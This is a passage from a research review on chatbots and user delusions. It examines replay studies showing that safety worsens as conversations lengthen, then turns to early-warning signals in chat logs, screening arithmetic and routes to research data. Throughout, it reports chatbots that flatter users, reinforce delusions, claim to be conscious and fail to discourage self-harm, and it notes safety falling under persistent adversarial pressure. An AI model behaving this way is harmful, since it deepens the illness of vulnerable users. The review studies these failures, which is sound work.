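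The fairest comparison is therefore between the models that the team itself ran. All of them produced less delusional content than the original chatbots, but so did GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, so the reduction alone is not evidence of progress.

### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

To test the effect of length, the team added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of each history, keeping the user's latest message the same. They did this only with GPT-5.4 because long inputs are expensive. With 350 extra messages, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

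These percentages cover every reply in the selected stretches, including replies to messages that did not mention suicide, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 ignored three or four out of ten suicidal messages. The 40 histories for this behaviour come from only six people.

The two figures also cover different conversations, since the 30.0% includes all the histories and the 41.1% includes only those with at least 350 earlier messages. People in the longest conversations may have written in ways that made any model less likely to step in. The team repeated its analysis on a constant set of histories for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

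Longer histories also contain more of the original chatbot's bad replies, which a model may simply continue. The earlier analysis of these logs had suggested that a chatbot's delusional messages make its next ones more likely to be delusional too. To allow for this, the team fitted the equation

y = α + β_d (N / 100) + β_p (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows a behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. β_d is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same, and ε is unexplained variation. For GPT-5.4, 100 more messages made the new reply about 6 percentage points more likely to contain relationship talk, about 4 points more likely to contain delusional content, and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were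 too small to distinguish from zero.

The team concludes that length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour. But the equation controls for the share of delusional replies, not their number. Suppose a selected stretch has ten chatbot replies, eight of them delusional. The 100 messages before it contain another 50 chatbot replies, 20 of them delusional. Adding those messages lowers the share from 80% to 47% but raises the number from 8 to 28. If the number affects how the chatbot responds, the estimated effect of length will wrongly include some of that effect. The equation also doesn't control for what the user wrote in the added messages.

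### What "length" can mean

A long conversation contains more text, usually of the same kind, and the user has often become more committed to an idea. The remedy depends on which of these causes the problem. A company could shorten the history if the cause is the amount of text, or remove the chatbot's worst replies if the model is copying them. If the cause is the user's insistence, the company has to train the model to withstand it.

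Length alone has some effect. Jain and Park tested this by asking models for advice on situations in which the user had behaved badly. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They placed the participant's real conversations before some questions and unrelated conversations of the same total length before others. The unrelated text raised sycophancy by 9 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 15 in Llama 4 Scout, compared with 12 and 25 for the real conversations. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced nonsense with many of the long inputs, and the researchers excluded those cases.

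Yet on Gemini, short stored user profiles that only summarised a participant's conversations had almost four times the effect of the conversations themselves. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of the difference. Neither the conversations nor the profiles had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

More text can also make a model miss a warning sign. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of real psychotherapy transcripts. Models detected the suicidal thoughts less reliably when they appeared later in the conversation. The inserted statement was the same at each depth, so the user had not become more distressed, but the content of the therapy transcripts, and not only their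 length, may have affected detection.

The kind of text also matters. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered the same question before and after a task. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political figures and thinkers. The changes generally increased with the amount of reading for conservative texts, while for progressive texts they tended to appear early if they appeared at all.

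Debating an opponent seems to change a model's positions more than reading does. GPT-5 changed its position on 54.7% of questions about morality and safety after ten rounds of debate with another model, but on only 13.5% of the political questions after reading. The questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while its choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

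*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested language models against users who keep pressing for unsafe replies. Safety fell as conversations grew longer, to as low as 15% in the longest ones. A person in a delusional spiral is rarely trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but may be just as persistent.

Replays could separate these explanations more clearly. Researchers could keep the user's last message and put one of three histories before it: 350 unrelated messages, 350 messages from the spiral, or the same 350 with the chatbot's replies made neutral. If only the full spiral made the next reply worse, the chatbot's earlier replies would be the likely cause. The likely cause would be the user's messages if the version with neutral replies made the next reply just as bad.

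### When more context helps

Some models respond better after a long delusional conversation than without one. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test messages. In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication.

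Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so length was not the main reason for its risky replies. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher on safety when given more of the conversation.

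This makes sense if the conversation history also gives the model evidence about the user. A novelist might ask a single odd question about simulations, but after 116 turns it is much clearer that Lee is unwell. A capable model can use that information, while a weaker one continues in the same style.

The study used a single invented conversation and 12 test messages, which each model answered once at each length. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises it for using a loosely controlled script. This weakens conclusions about length more than comparisons between the models. All five models received the same text, but the conversation becomes more delusional as it gets longer.

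In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the odds that a model acknowledged the danger rose by 62% for roughly every two turns. Here too, a longer conversation gave the model more evidence, because the user disclosed more risk factors as it went on.

Models may fail to connect pieces of evidence scattered across a conversation. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote an everyday conversation in which a user asks for help with tasks such as answering a friend and cooking with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the message at turn 21 or one at a time from turn 1 to turn 21. Both versions had the same number of turns. Two mental health support workers decided what kind of reply each case required.

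| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions, so the drop for four of the models is a real weakness. The drop may exaggerate that weakness, because Peart and colleagues scored only the reply at turn 21. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and then simply answered the next question would count as failing.

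Context may help most when the latest message already prompts the model to consider earlier ones. This could explain why GPT-5.2 improved with a long history, while GPT-5.5 almost never met the standard when the signs were spread out. Lee's final messages were alarming in themselves, but the user at turn 21 mentioned one more small problem in passing.

### What companies say about long conversations

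OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and looking for ways to make them work across separate ones. It did not say how often such failures happened or after how many messages.

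In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, responded appropriately to 97.2% and 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. The gap was much larger when the models continued real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared as feedback. In these, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately only 36% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.5.

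Replays can also reveal weaknesses that simulated conversations miss. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But when Opus 4.5 continued real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic, it changed course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not checked that each conversation contained something to correct, so the ideal score is unknown and probably below 100%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which some users may find excessive.

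Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests before a release, suggest uneven progress among newer Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the system prompt on its website largely dealt with this and other problems. Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns, according to Anthropic, though its replies were sometimes too long and detailed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in such conversations. These results compare models with each other, so they do not show whether any of them gets worse as a conversation gets longer.

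The effect of the system prompt is a reason for caution about most of the experiments above. *DelusionEval*, Nicholls and colleagues, and Peart and colleagues all tested models through an API, a connection for software developers, without the system prompts that companies add to their own apps. Those prompts could make a chatbot safer, as Anthropic found, while an app's memory could make it more sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore compares API replies with those from the chat interfaces people use, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Testing the apps themselves over hundreds of turns would be slower and more expensive, but would come closer to the conversations in which people have reported harm.

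## Whether signals in the logs could give early warning

Replays show how a chatbot replies once a conversation has gone wrong, but it would be more useful to detect the problem earlier. An early-warning signal is a feature of a log that is measurable before harm begins and predicts the harm better than chance. Researchers have suggested several candidates, such as night-time use and claims that the chatbot is alive, and some are more common among troubled users. But no published study appears to show that any of them comes before a delusion and predicts it.

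### What a signal has to show

Suppose a man starts writing to ChatGPT at three in the morning in March and goes into hospital with delusions in May. His night-time messages would be a useful warning only if they began before the delusions, which may have started weeks before he went into hospital. They would also have to add to what his earlier messages showed. If he had always used ChatGPT at night, or had written in February that it was alive, we would learn little from the March messages. The warning would also be useful only if people who stay well send such messages less often. Many students and shift workers are awake at three in the morning, so researchers have to study their logs too.

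Researchers then have to test the signal on people whose logs they did not use to find it, because anyone who searches 19 logs for 28 features will probably find some that, by chance, seem to come before delusions.

Even dating the onset of harm is difficult. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others who knew them. Only 86 gave a date for when the harm began. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was 4 months, but fewer than half of the reports gave either length, and the two medians come from different sets of reports. They therefore suggest only weakly that many people used a chatbot for months before they became ill, which would leave time for a warning.

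### Causes, early symptoms and shared causes

The man's night-time messages could come before his delusion for several reasons. Talking to ChatGPT may keep him awake, and lack of sleep may help to bring on the illness. The delusion may already be forming, and he may be staying up to ask ChatGPT about it. Or he may be entering a manic episode, which first makes him sleepless and talkative and later delusional.

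The user's messages could give warning in all of these cases. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident quoted by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. A doctor who hears about the showers can act, even though they do not cause the mania.

A company that wants to change its chatbot also needs to know why the man is awake. Closing the app at midnight might protect him if chatting keeps him up, but would probably do little if mania does.

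More than one of these explanations can apply to a real case. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, starting three months before they took her to hospital. She had delusions of grandeur, was hearing voices, and had not slept for a week. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

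The girl also probably had a viral illness, drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, was under pressure at school and had a family history of mood disorders. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. Her parents could have acted on the night-time use without knowing which of these had caused it. But the case is poor evidence that a chatbot with better replies would have kept her well.

### Long conversations and frequent use

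Conversation length is an obvious candidate for an early warning signal because some chatbots give worse replies as a conversation grows. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found the same pattern when chatbots talked to simulated users with different mental health problems. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built some simulated users from the Reddit histories of people who described delusions and, as a control group, others from forums unrelated to mental health. Simulated users cannot fall ill, so these studies can test how chatbots behave but not whether conversation length predicts harm to people.

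Among real users, frequent use has a clearer link with psychosis risk than long sessions do. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Of the 846 who had used a chatbot, 241 scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they cause. A score above the cutoff means a clinician should take a closer look, but it doesn't mean the person will develop psychosis.

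| Habit | Lower risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Spends more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (not significant) |

This fits the donated logs of people who reported delusions, in which many spirals spanned hundreds of fairly short conversations. A regression on those logs linked romance to longer conversations, but it does not show that length comes before harm either.

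Frequent use would still be a poor warning sign. Flagging everyone who uses a chatbot several times a day would identify only 22% of the people at elevated risk and would wrongly flag about 10% of everyone else. The survey also measured use and symptoms at the same time, so unusual experiences may have led people to use chatbots more.

### Night-time and accelerating use

The best data on night-time use concern depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others.

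The two groups overlap heavily. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, so if night-time use follows a bell curve in both groups and we picked one person from each at random, the one with more symptoms would be the heavier night-time user only about 60% of the time. The questionnaire covers only the previous two weeks, so the study cannot show whether night-time use rose before the symptoms did. Sehgal and colleagues mention insomnia, shift work and caring for others as possible explanations.

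Night-time use before delusions is also worth studying, because *Chatbots and delusions* proposes loss of sleep as one of four ways chatbots might bring on mania. Yet only 15.7% of the 185 Human Line reports mention lost sleep, and 22.7% mention intensive use. These figures may be too low, because people described what had happened in their own words and may have left things out.

Accelerating use would be easy to measure, but no one seems to have tested whether it comes before a delusion. A company would need only the times of a user's messages, not their text, and could track use across conversations. Comparing each person with their own past would avoid flagging people who have always worked at night. But a student with a deadline and a person becoming manic might both triple their use in a week.

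### Emotional cues and isolation

Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy ChatGPT users whose chats contained emotional cues more often over time. These cues are the only candidate warning sign for which researchers have published trends for individual users, but the study did not find out whether those users later came to harm.

Romantic interest seems to be a poor predictor of delusion over the next few messages. In the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users were less likely than usual to endorse a delusion in the three messages after expressing romantic interest, with odds about 0.4 times the baseline. Romantic interest may still precede delusions by weeks or months, which this comparison would miss.

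Isolation appears in 56.8% of the Human Line reports, but the published totals imply that about 84% of relatives and others mentioned it, compared with about 31% of users. The form for relatives asks directly whether the person withdrew from others, which may explain part of the gap. Users may also not notice their own isolation, or relatives may be more likely to write about people who are more severely ill.

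Chat logs contain only the user's account of their social life, so they may not show that someone has stopped seeing friends. Explicit statements such as "nobody understands me" are easy to detect, and the LLM annotator in Moore and colleagues' study agreed well with people on such messages. But even people with more depressive symptoms rarely wrote about loneliness or isolation in Sehgal and colleagues' data. It came up in 2.2% of their conversations, compared with 0.8% among the others.

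### Claims of sentience, grand significance and saved personas

All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. Among the 102 Human Line reports that clearly described delusions, 46% involved a belief that AI is conscious. This belief is hard to use as an early warning because it is often part of the delusion. By the time a detector flags a user saying that ChatGPT has woken up, the harm may already have begun.

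The chatbot's own claims would be more useful as an early warning if they came before the user's delusions. Mehta and colleagues showed that a delusional message from the chatbot helps predict whether the user's next message will be delusional, but their model covers only people who became delusional and does not predict when their delusions began.

Messages that give the user's ideas grand significance have the same problem. Most people whose chatbot calls an ordinary business plan revolutionary presumably do not become delusional, though no study has measured how many do. The LLM annotator was also especially unreliable at labelling these messages.

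Some of the 19 users tried to carry a persona into new conversations by opening each one with the same text, which would be easy to detect. But novelists and programmers also reuse long instructions, and no one has compared how often they do so. Such a text is probably also a late sign, because users who fear that "their" chatbot will disappear already believe it is someone. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on earlier chats by itself, so its users have less need to paste anything.

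### Detectors on ordinary conversations

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft ran the same detector on ordinary and delusional conversations. It checks only the chatbot's replies, looking for eight behaviours such as claiming consciousness, claiming emotions and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. A classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges them. The system flags a reply only if both agree.

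It flagged 14.9% of replies in conversations from *DelusionEval* and 1.5% of replies in a random sample of English conversations from WildChat. The behaviours are much more common in the delusional conversations, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Moore and colleagues selected the *DelusionEval* conversations partly for such behaviours, and the WildChat replies come from older models.

The 1.5% figure is doubtful. The language model flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat replies when it judged them all on its own, and a system that needs the model to confirm each flag should not flag several times as many.

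Either rate is too high for a single flag to serve as an alarm. If each reply has an independent 1.5% chance of being flagged, someone who gets 100 replies in a week has a 78% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.985^100). At 0.4%, the chance is still 33%.

Counting repeated flags might work better. In the *DelusionEval* conversations, a reply that reinforced the user's attachment was about seven times as likely as an average reply to be followed by another such reply. But Akpinar and colleagues compared each reply with the average over all conversations, so a few conversations full of such replies could be enough to produce this pattern. Ordinary role play could also produce it. In chats from the companion app Replika, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body, and most of the flagged replies contained stage directions.

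In human checks, the system usually recognised the behaviours it is meant to find, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. In one set of replies from the delusional logs, a person agreed with 96.6% of its flags. These checks did not test whether users came to harm. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link the flags to what happens to users, and they warn against using flags to judge individual users.

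### Predicting symptoms in new people

Sehgal and colleagues trained models on four fifths of their participants and tested how well the models could predict which of the rest had at least moderate depressive symptoms. The best model, which used categories of words in users' messages, had an AUROC of 0.591. This means it would score a random person with such symptoms higher than a random person without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

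At its standard threshold, the model flagged 49% of the people with symptoms, and 34% of its alerts were correct. About a quarter of the participants had symptoms, so flagging people at random would have been correct about 25% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak to justify silently screening private chats.

Models can do better with clinical data. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that some language models identified people at risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy from transcripts of psychiatric interviews. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* describes a model that used British health records to estimate the risk of psychotic and bipolar disorders over six years. Its C-index, a measure similar to AUROC that accounts for time, was 0.80.

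Ordinary chats may not work as well as these interviews, because an interviewer asks every patient about the symptoms that matter, while a person asking ChatGPT for a recipe may reveal nothing about them. Even when a conversation does reveal symptoms, a chatbot may recognise them late. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, treated a user's messages as signs of illness only after long and increasingly psychotic exchanges.

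### What hospital records add

Hospital records contain diagnoses, which chat logs usually lack. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings, and found matches for 126 patients. The notes for 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often delusions (11 patients). The notes for 32 described apparently constructive uses, such as companionship or learning about an illness. Doctors had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, so 38 out of 53,974 is not an estimate of how often harm occurs.

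For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. Of these, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 18% of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and about 29% of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

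People in the early stages of psychosis may therefore be especially vulnerable, although doctors may ask more questions when a patient first becomes ill. The groups did not differ significantly in earlier hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. If this is typical, many logs would show an illness that had already begun. An alert could still help people who are already ill get treatment sooner. But the judgments were based on doctors' notes, and neither hospital study had the patients' chats, so neither could examine what the logs looked like beforehand.

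### Screening a million users

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alerts if few users are ill. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700 people in a million. A detector that finds 80% of them would raise 560 true alerts. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, it would also raise about 9,990 false alerts, so about 5% of its alerts would be right.

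In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of true cases that the detector finds and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

| Base rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1% | 560 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.07% | 0.1% | 560 | 1,000 | 36% |
| 0.007% | 1% | 56 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
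| 0.007% | 0.1% | 56 | 1,000 | 5% |

The table includes a lower base rate because the 0.07% figure includes everyone who shows signs now, even those who have been ill for months. Early warning requires finding people who are about to become ill, and there must be fewer of them in any given week. The lower rate assumes they are a tenth as common, but nobody knows the true figure.

The 0.07% also comes from a classifier that makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, more than 40% of the people counted would not be showing such signs. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, noting that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

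No known detector reaches the error rates in the table. Sehgal and colleagues' depression model wrongly flagged about 32% of people without symptoms. At that rate, and with a base rate of 0.07%, only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

Repeating the test every week raises a user's chance of getting a false alert. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, a healthy user would have a 41% chance of at least one false alert in a year if the errors were independent. In practice, the detector would probably flag some people repeatedly, such as a novelist writing about a conscious machine.

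Combining signals could help a great deal. Suppose a company flags a user only when two signals are present, each of which finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users. If the signals are independent, together they find 64% of cases and wrongly flag only 0.01% of other users. That gives 448 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 82% of alerts are correct. But the signals may not be independent. The novelist may also work late at night, for example, and then the second signal does little to correct the first.

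### What a weak alert could justify

If 5% of alerts are right, 19 out of 20 go to people who are not ill. That may be acceptable for a reminder to take a break, which takes a healthy user a few seconds to read. OpenAI already shows such reminders during long sessions, though its announcement includes no evidence of how well they work.

A company could also respond to an alert by changing how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The chatbot could ask about sleep, suggest talking to a friend or agree less readily, and most users would lose little if the alert were wrong. The best reply is less clear. Clinicians who rated replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

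Some changes can be made without an alert. A company that thinks its chatbot should never claim to be conscious can train the model not to do so with anyone. That would protect people whom a detector misses, but it could also spoil role play for users who know it is fiction.

Stronger responses carry more risk. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn that abruptly ending a conversation may do harm, because patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely. Frequent interruptions may also drive people away. Those who move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards may be worse off, and the first company would no longer see what happened to them.

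A weak alert cannot justify contacting a relative, an employer or the police. Nineteen out of 20 calls would reveal a healthy person's private conversations, and a call could make matters worse for someone who already believes that others are watching them. It is different if a user describes a plan to kill someone, because the company would then be responding to a present danger rather than a prediction.

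The case for monitoring is that the harm can be severe and that software may detect it before any person does. Four of the Human Line reports describe deaths by suicide. Companies already use language models to search conversations for signs of crisis, so responding gently to those signs might require little additional surveillance.

But many people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is judging them. If they learn that it is assessing their sanity, the most troubled may stop writing openly. A transcript is also an unreliable guide to someone's state of mind. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, and that patients with very disordered thoughts may pose no danger.

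Sehgal and colleagues suggest responses that leave more control with the user, such as an optional summary of recurring themes, or a pointer to help that appears only when someone discloses much more than they usually do. For children, Sarma suggests that companies might alert parents, but says researchers first need data to decide when to do so.

Monitoring is easier to defend for people who know they are at risk and ask for it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that doctors and patients consider a plan to restrict chatbot use during acute psychosis. A similar plan could include alerts. Suppose 1,000 people with bipolar disorder sign up and 50 of them relapse in a given month. A detector that finds 80% of relapses and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 40 true alerts and about ten false ones. Patients could also decide,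 while they are well, who should receive an alert.

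## What data researchers would need and how they could get it

No existing dataset allows a proper test of whether chat logs can give early warning of a delusion. Researchers would need records from before people fell ill, and the same kind of records for similar people who stayed well.

### The records a study would need

If a woman started using ChatGPT in January and went into hospital with delusions in June, researchers would need all her conversations in order, including ordinary ones about recipes for comparison. They would need the time of each message to see whether she began writing at night, and the model version to see whether a change in April followed an update. They would also need her settings and any text that the chatbot's memory added to the model's input.

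The date when a user fell ill should come from a doctor or an interview. If researchers took the date from the same messages they searched for warning signs, they could easily mistake part of the illness for a warning of it.

| Source | Follows a person across conversations | Records what happened to the person | Includes people known to have stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | No | No | No |
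| WildChat | Roughly, by hashed address | No | No |
| Copilot logs (Hicke and Tomlinson) | Yes, for up to six months | No | No |
| Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | No | Only what users mention | No |
| Donated ChatGPT histories (Karnam and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Logs of delusions (Moore and colleagues) | Partly | Users' own reports | No |
| ChatGPT histories (Sehgal and colleagues) | Yes | One depression questionnaire | Only for depression |
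| Danish and Tennessee hospital records | No chats | Diagnoses | Other patients only |

None of these studies reports analysing the text that a memory feature gave the model. Sehgal and colleagues studied the histories that come closest to the ideal, but they did not measure psychosis.

### How many people it would take

Nobody knows how often chatbot users develop serious delusions. If 1 user in 10,000 has a serious episode within six months, the number of users needed to find 200 cases is

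200 / 0.0001 = 2,000,000

Researchers could expect about 0.08 cases among the 837 heaviest users in WildChat, so there is a 92% chance that none of them would have an episode. Even if heavy use multiplied the risk by ten, researchers could expect fewer than one case.

They would not have to read two million histories, however. Epidemiologists often use a nested case-control study, which compares everyone in a large group who falls ill with a small sample of those who don't. Here it would have four steps:

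1. Define a group of two million users and keep their logs for six months.
2. Find the 200 who have a serious episode, and date the first symptoms.
3. For each of them, randomly choose four users of similar age and from the same country who were still well on that date.
4. Analyse all 1,000 histories up to that date, without telling the people who label them which users fell ill.

This cuts the number of histories by a factor of 2,000 and loses little precision. A study with m controls per case is roughly m / (m + 1) as efficient as one that uses everybody, so four controls give about 80% efficiency. Ten controls would raise this to 91% but more than double the number of histories.

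The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study had about 700 turns in an average six months. At that rate, 1,000 histories would contain about 1.4 million messages, less than four times as many as Moore and colleagues labelled with an LLM annotator. The number would probably be smaller, because most people use ChatGPT less than these donors.

Suppose 10% of healthy users often write at night, and doing so doubles the odds of a later episode. A study with 200 cases and 800 controls would have about a 90% chance of detecting this effect. With 20 cases and 80 controls, the chance would be 17%. If the researchers tested 28 features and corrected for the number of tests, even the larger study would detect the effect only about half the time.

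If researchers match controls to cases by hours of ChatGPT use, the two groups will have similar hours, and the study cannot show whether heavy use predicts illness.

### Starting with patients

Finding the 200 cases may be harder than reading their chats. A company has the logs of millions of users, but hospitals hold the diagnoses. Linking the two for two million people would require the company and hospitals to share a vast number of private records.

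A cheaper study would start in clinics. Doctors would ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis whether they had used a chatbot, and invite those who said yes to donate their chat histories. Researchers would then recruit similar chatbot users without psychosis.

The doctors would have to invite all such patients, whether or not anyone blamed the chatbot. If they invited only patients whose delusions had grown in conversations with ChatGPT, the logs would contain delusional conversations by definition. This kind of study also could not show how common such episodes are, because researchers choose the ratio of sick to healthy people in advance.

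Recruiting 200 patients seems feasible for a group of large hospitals, since Bergson and colleagues found 28 people with chatbot-related psychosis at just one. Patients may be unable to give valid consent during an episode, so researchers might have to wait until they recover, which would exclude some of the most severe cases.

### Seven ways to get the data

| Route | Who decides | What researchers can see | Who is missing |
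|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Each user | Exported histories | People who refuse or have deleted their chats |
| Company partnership | The company | Usually totals | Users of other chatbots |
| Secure room | The company or an outside host | Results of their own code, perhaps some text | People whose data the host excludes |
| Shared adverse-event records | The company | Reported and borderline cases | People whom nobody reports or flags |
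| Vetted access under EU law | A national regulator | Non-public data, perhaps including chats | Users of smaller services |
| Reports to US states | The legislature | Yearly counts | People whom the company's detector misses |
| Lawsuits | Courts and the parties | Mostly excerpts | People who do not sue |

Researchers can already collect chat logs without a company's permission by asking users to donate them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues built a website where ChatGPT users could upload their copies. About half of the 300 donors lived in the United States, so donation can work outside Europe.

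The exported conversations include the time of each message and the model that replied. Karnam and colleagues do not list saved memories among the files, but Article 15 in principle covers any personal data the company holds, so users could ask for more than the standard export. The team paid $7 for each donor's conversations and survey answers. At that rate, data from two million donors would cost $14 million. Data from 1,000 people for a case-control study would cost $7,000, although people with psychosis and carefully matched controls would be more expensive to recruit than members of an online survey panel.

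Analysis can also drop the longest conversations from donated data. Karnam and colleagues labeled the chats with GPT-4o, which could not process those that exceeded its input limit. Together with formatting errors, this left 246 conversations without valid labels. These were only 0.2% of the total, but a study of spirals might need them.

### What companies could share

A company partnership gives researchers far more users. Hicke, for example, studied Copilot during an internship at Microsoft. But the company's safeguards would make rare harm difficult to study. Hicke and Tomlinson reported only totals covering more than 200 users, a rule that would block separate results for any group of 200 or fewer. They also could not release the Copilot data, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat and published the code and labels from that version.

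Voluntary access can also end when a company changes its mind. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to study its platforms, the following year. A study that follows people for years needs an agreement that the company cannot cancel at will.

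In a secure room, outside researchers write the analysis and the host runs it on data that never leave its computers. If researchers received only totals, they could not check the labels. Anthropic's arrangement with outside groups had the same weakness. A better version would let a few approved researchers read the 1,000 selected histories inside the room, with the users' consent, and take out only the results.

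Companies can reasonably object that people who confide in a chatbot don't expect academics to read what they write. But employees and contractors already read some conversations. OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). This weakens the claim that nobody outside the company can safely see them. A privacy advocate could equally take it as a reason to let fewer people read private chats.

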